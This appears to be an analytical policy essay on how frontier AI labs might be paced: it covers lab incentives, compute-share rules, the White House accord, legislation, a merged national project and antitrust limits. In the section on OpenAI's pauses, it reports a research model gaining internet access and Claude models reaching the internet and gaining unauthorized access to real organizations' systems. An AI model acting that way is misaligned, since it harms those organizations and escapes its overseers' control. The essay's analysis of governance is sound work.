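Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to go public. A common limit on speed would suit a company in that position, because if every lab slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead without having to move as fast.

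A trailing lab could have the opposite motive, because a limit on only the most capable models would hold back Anthropic and OpenAI while xAI caught up. Musk's three-word statement also didn't commit him to anything. In 2023 he signed a public call for a pause in AI development, then announced xAI a few months later.

Statements deserve more weight when the speaker risks something by making them. Employees who own shares in their labs could lose money in a slowdown, though asking for the tools to slow down is much less risky than slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same access as an employee, which exposes the companies to embarrassing findings, so their promises deserve more weight than general support for pacing. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf was unimpressed even by the promises, and replied in *Okay, But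 Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Investors also put pressure on labs, though lab leaders seldom mention it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, with much of that committing the company for years. A lab with such bills needs fast-growing revenue even if every competitor, at home and in China, is far behind, and better models are the most obvious way to get it.

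### How the AI Futures Project would spend the lead

Amodei does not estimate in his essay how much the United States could slow down without losing its lead. The AI Futures Project had done so a few weeks earlier, in its August proposals for domestic rules. It put the American lead in capability at four to eight months. Because Chinese labs rely heavily on American models and algorithms, it estimated that they would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. That year is roughly the total delay the United States could accept without an international agreement.

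The Project offers four kinds of rule. It would start with the simplest and move towards the risk limit, using only one of the two kinds in between.

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to customers | Only a stopgap |
| Compute minimums | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Buys most of its time while models are still fairly weak |
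| Older models only | AI research uses models that finished training nine months ago | Auditors must recognize when an AI is doing research |
| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk a month per company | Depends on assessors' judgment |

An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much work is both. The second rule addresses this by requiring labs to publish everything they do with their safety compute. A lab that hid capability research there would use its own compute and share the benefit with every competitor, so it has little reason to cheat. The Project would start with about 5 percent of compute and raise the figure once the system worked.

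Putting the 70 and 25 percent minimums into Gan's model of racing labs gives a rough estimate of their effect. The Project assumes that published safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute, bringing the effective total to 10 percent. The labs would then finish in about 28 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 19 percent. The 10-month delay fits within the one-year budget. The estimate depends on Gan's assumptions, several of which come from the Project.

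How quickly a slowdown uses up the lead depends on how much of their progress Chinese labs copy. Suppose they are six months behind and get a fifth of their progress from their own research and the rest from American work, as in the simple version of Gan's two-country model. If the American labs stop for a year, the lead disappears. If they work at half speed for a year, about three months of it remain, because the American labs keep advancing and the Chinese labs have less and less to copy. If the American labs then return to full speed, the lead grows back to more than five months within another year. This supports the Project's argument that the United States could pace itself and speed up again if China came too close.

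A smaller lead leaves a smaller budget for slowing down. If the lead is three months, as Raschka recently estimated, and the proportions stay the same, a halted leader would be caught in about six months instead of 12. Chip denial could lengthen both the lead and the catch-up time, which is the most convincing safety argument for controls. But that argument holds only if somebody imposes the slowdown.

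The Project also argues that American labs cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so racing to superhuman AI could hand it to China almost immediately. Pacing while the labs improve their security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. It also hopes that China, which has its own reasons to fear unsafe AI, might adopt similar rules. The Project would tighten the American risk limit if China did and relax it if China sped up.

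Gan and the Project disagree about when to slow down. The Project prefers rules that slow progress near the end of the race, when the danger is greatest and the most capable AI can help with safety. In Gan's two-country simulations, such rules can backfire if the follower keeps racing. The Project's preference is probably right if China slows down too, but risky if it does not. Domestic rules can gain at most about a year, by the Project's estimate, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades.

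### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own work while others debated a common slowdown. Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which Axios reported alongside the company's plan to rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes the company made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

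Competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI announced the August pause, and Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October. Outsiders can infer little about either company's training from these dates, because a finished model can wait weeks for release and labs do not publish their training schedules. A rival could therefore have slowed down unnoticed. Anthropic responded to the July breach by searching about 141,000 of its evaluation records for similar problems. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. There is no public sign that Anthropic also paused.

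These pauses show that a lab with a close American competitor can stop when it sees a concrete danger. OpenAI also gave up little by pausing. In Gan's model, each month of delay lowers a lab's odds of beating a level rival by about 7 percent. If OpenAI had stopped completely for both the August and the September pauses, about 25 days in all, its chance of winning a three-way race would have fallen from 33.3 to about 32 percent. That is a loss of around 2 percent of everything the lab stood to gain, and the actual loss was smaller because the August pause covered only part of its training. A year's pause would cut the chance to about 17 percent. OpenAI's conduct is therefore weak evidence about whether any lab would accept the kind of delay Amodei wants.

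### The White House accord

On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang at the meeting, with Greg Brockman representing OpenAI. All five competing labs accepted the same text, the closest they have come to acting as one.

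The companies promised four layers of control, which Gan describes:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

They will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It does not limit how fast a lab may develop AI or require anyone to publish audit results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signers wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White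 House was considering this.

Gan uses the model of racing labs to estimate what the accord could achieve if it made every lab do more safety work. Raising each lab's safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 67.5 percent. Raising it to 25 percent lowers the chance only to 53.6 percent, because labs respond by racing harder.

Racing harder explains only part of the disappointing result. If the labs kept capability research at 50 percent while raising safety to 25, the same equations would give a risk of about 46 percent. The extra racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Most of the remaining danger comes from how fast the labs were already racing.

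The 53.6 percent figure is probably somewhat pessimistic. It is based on labs spending all their compute on research and safety and serving no customers, which is possible because Gan's model leaves out the income they earn along the way. A real lab that needed to pay for $517 billion of computing power would keep serving customers, so it could not race as hard. That is also why the AI Futures Project pairs its safety minimum with a minimum for customers, because together they take away the compute that a lab would otherwise use to speed up.

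Trump paired the accord with a refusal to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, China's president (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, had recommended using the two countries' official dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. The accord moved the American labs slightly towards Amodei's second step, but his third became less likely.

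### Making the limit a law

Congress could turn the United States into something close to the single player of the race models by binding every lab to one pace. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a basic version now with little preparation, though some rules would need new legislation. Under a law, labs would not have to worry about being the only one to slow down, and Congress could pass it without first persuading other countries. The Project also thinks state governments could enforce some of its proposals, which matters because states have been more willing to regulate than the federal government.

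OpenAI supports the principle. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that the choice belongs to democratic processes. The position is reasonable, but also convenient for a company that would like to keep going until a law arrives, because laws take time. Amodei complained about this slowness in June, when his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

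In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public use, according to the Center for American Progress. In August it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models but did not publish it. The June order shows that the government can act quickly, and it is the best argument that a binding rule is practical. But the order applied to one company and not its competitors, and a president could use the same power to punish a lab he disliked. The AI Futures Project expects limits on compute to be harder to abuse than limits based on an official's opinion of how risky a company is, since a compute limit would be the same percentage for every company.

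A law also has to cover speed. If Congress only wrote the accord's four layers into law, labs would face penalties for skipping an audit but not for racing. In Gan's model, they would have the same reasons to hurry as before.

### Merging the labs into one national project

The government could go further and put the leading developers into one project, as it did with the atomic bomb. The leader would then have no American competitor, so the domestic gap would no longer matter. In Gan's formula, the racing hurdle would fall to its level under a common rule.

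Most supporters of a national project care more about secrecy. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from foreign governments without state help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that private labs are exposed to espionage and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. Chip controls do little to stop this kind of theft, but better security would slow the spread of American ideas to China and leave more time for caution.

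But a merged project might not use its freedom to slow down. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. AI Futures' *Early US policy priorities for AGI* also lists a Manhattan Project to beat China among the plans people have proposed. A project with that purpose would behave like the single American racer in the models, but with high enmity and a government that measured success by speed. It would need a very long lead over China before its leaders felt able to wait.

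In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), researchers at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepted that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies but thought it could also intensify the race with China by provoking a Chinese equivalent. They were unsure whether security would improve, since a single government project would be an obvious target. They leaned against centralizing mainly because one project would control the most capable AI with no Western competitor to check it. That objection is hard to answer within a race model, because these models include the risk of an accident but not what the winner does with a system that works.

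### An agreement the antitrust laws allow

The labs could also agree on a pace among themselves. They would not need Congress to write detailed rules, and they understand their own technology better than any regulator does. Independent evaluators working inside each company could let each lab check whether the others were keeping the agreement, a condition Fudenberg and Koh found very important for restraint between two firms.

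American antitrust law makes this risky. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan notes that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act the Justice Department applies this more lenient test to qualifying research ventures and to work on standards. An agreement about how to test a model for dangerous abilities seems likely to qualify. A limit on research is harder to defend, because it restricts how quickly competitors improve their products. Gan also cites advice from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. These risks make executives cautious about discussing pace at all, and they are one reason Amodei says the second step of his plan needs government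 support.

An exemption limited to safety standards and research pace, with a continued ban on discussing prices or output, would remove most of the legal risk. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the labs' request for an exemption a ruse, and favour structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion is understandable, because companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can save money on research while customers pay for older models, and the agreed limit may keep a smaller competitor small. Gan does not claim that an exemption would be harmless either, and the model cannot measure the harm because it does not include prices.

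An exemption would only permit an agreement, and each lab would still gain by breaking it. If three labs slow to the pace of Gan's common rule, one that secretly speeds up improves its odds of winning the prize. A contract with large penalties and evaluators who can see the training runs might deter that. But the labs would have to write in the penalties themselves, and all five would have to join. A lab that stayed out, perhaps to catch up, could race against four that had promised not to.
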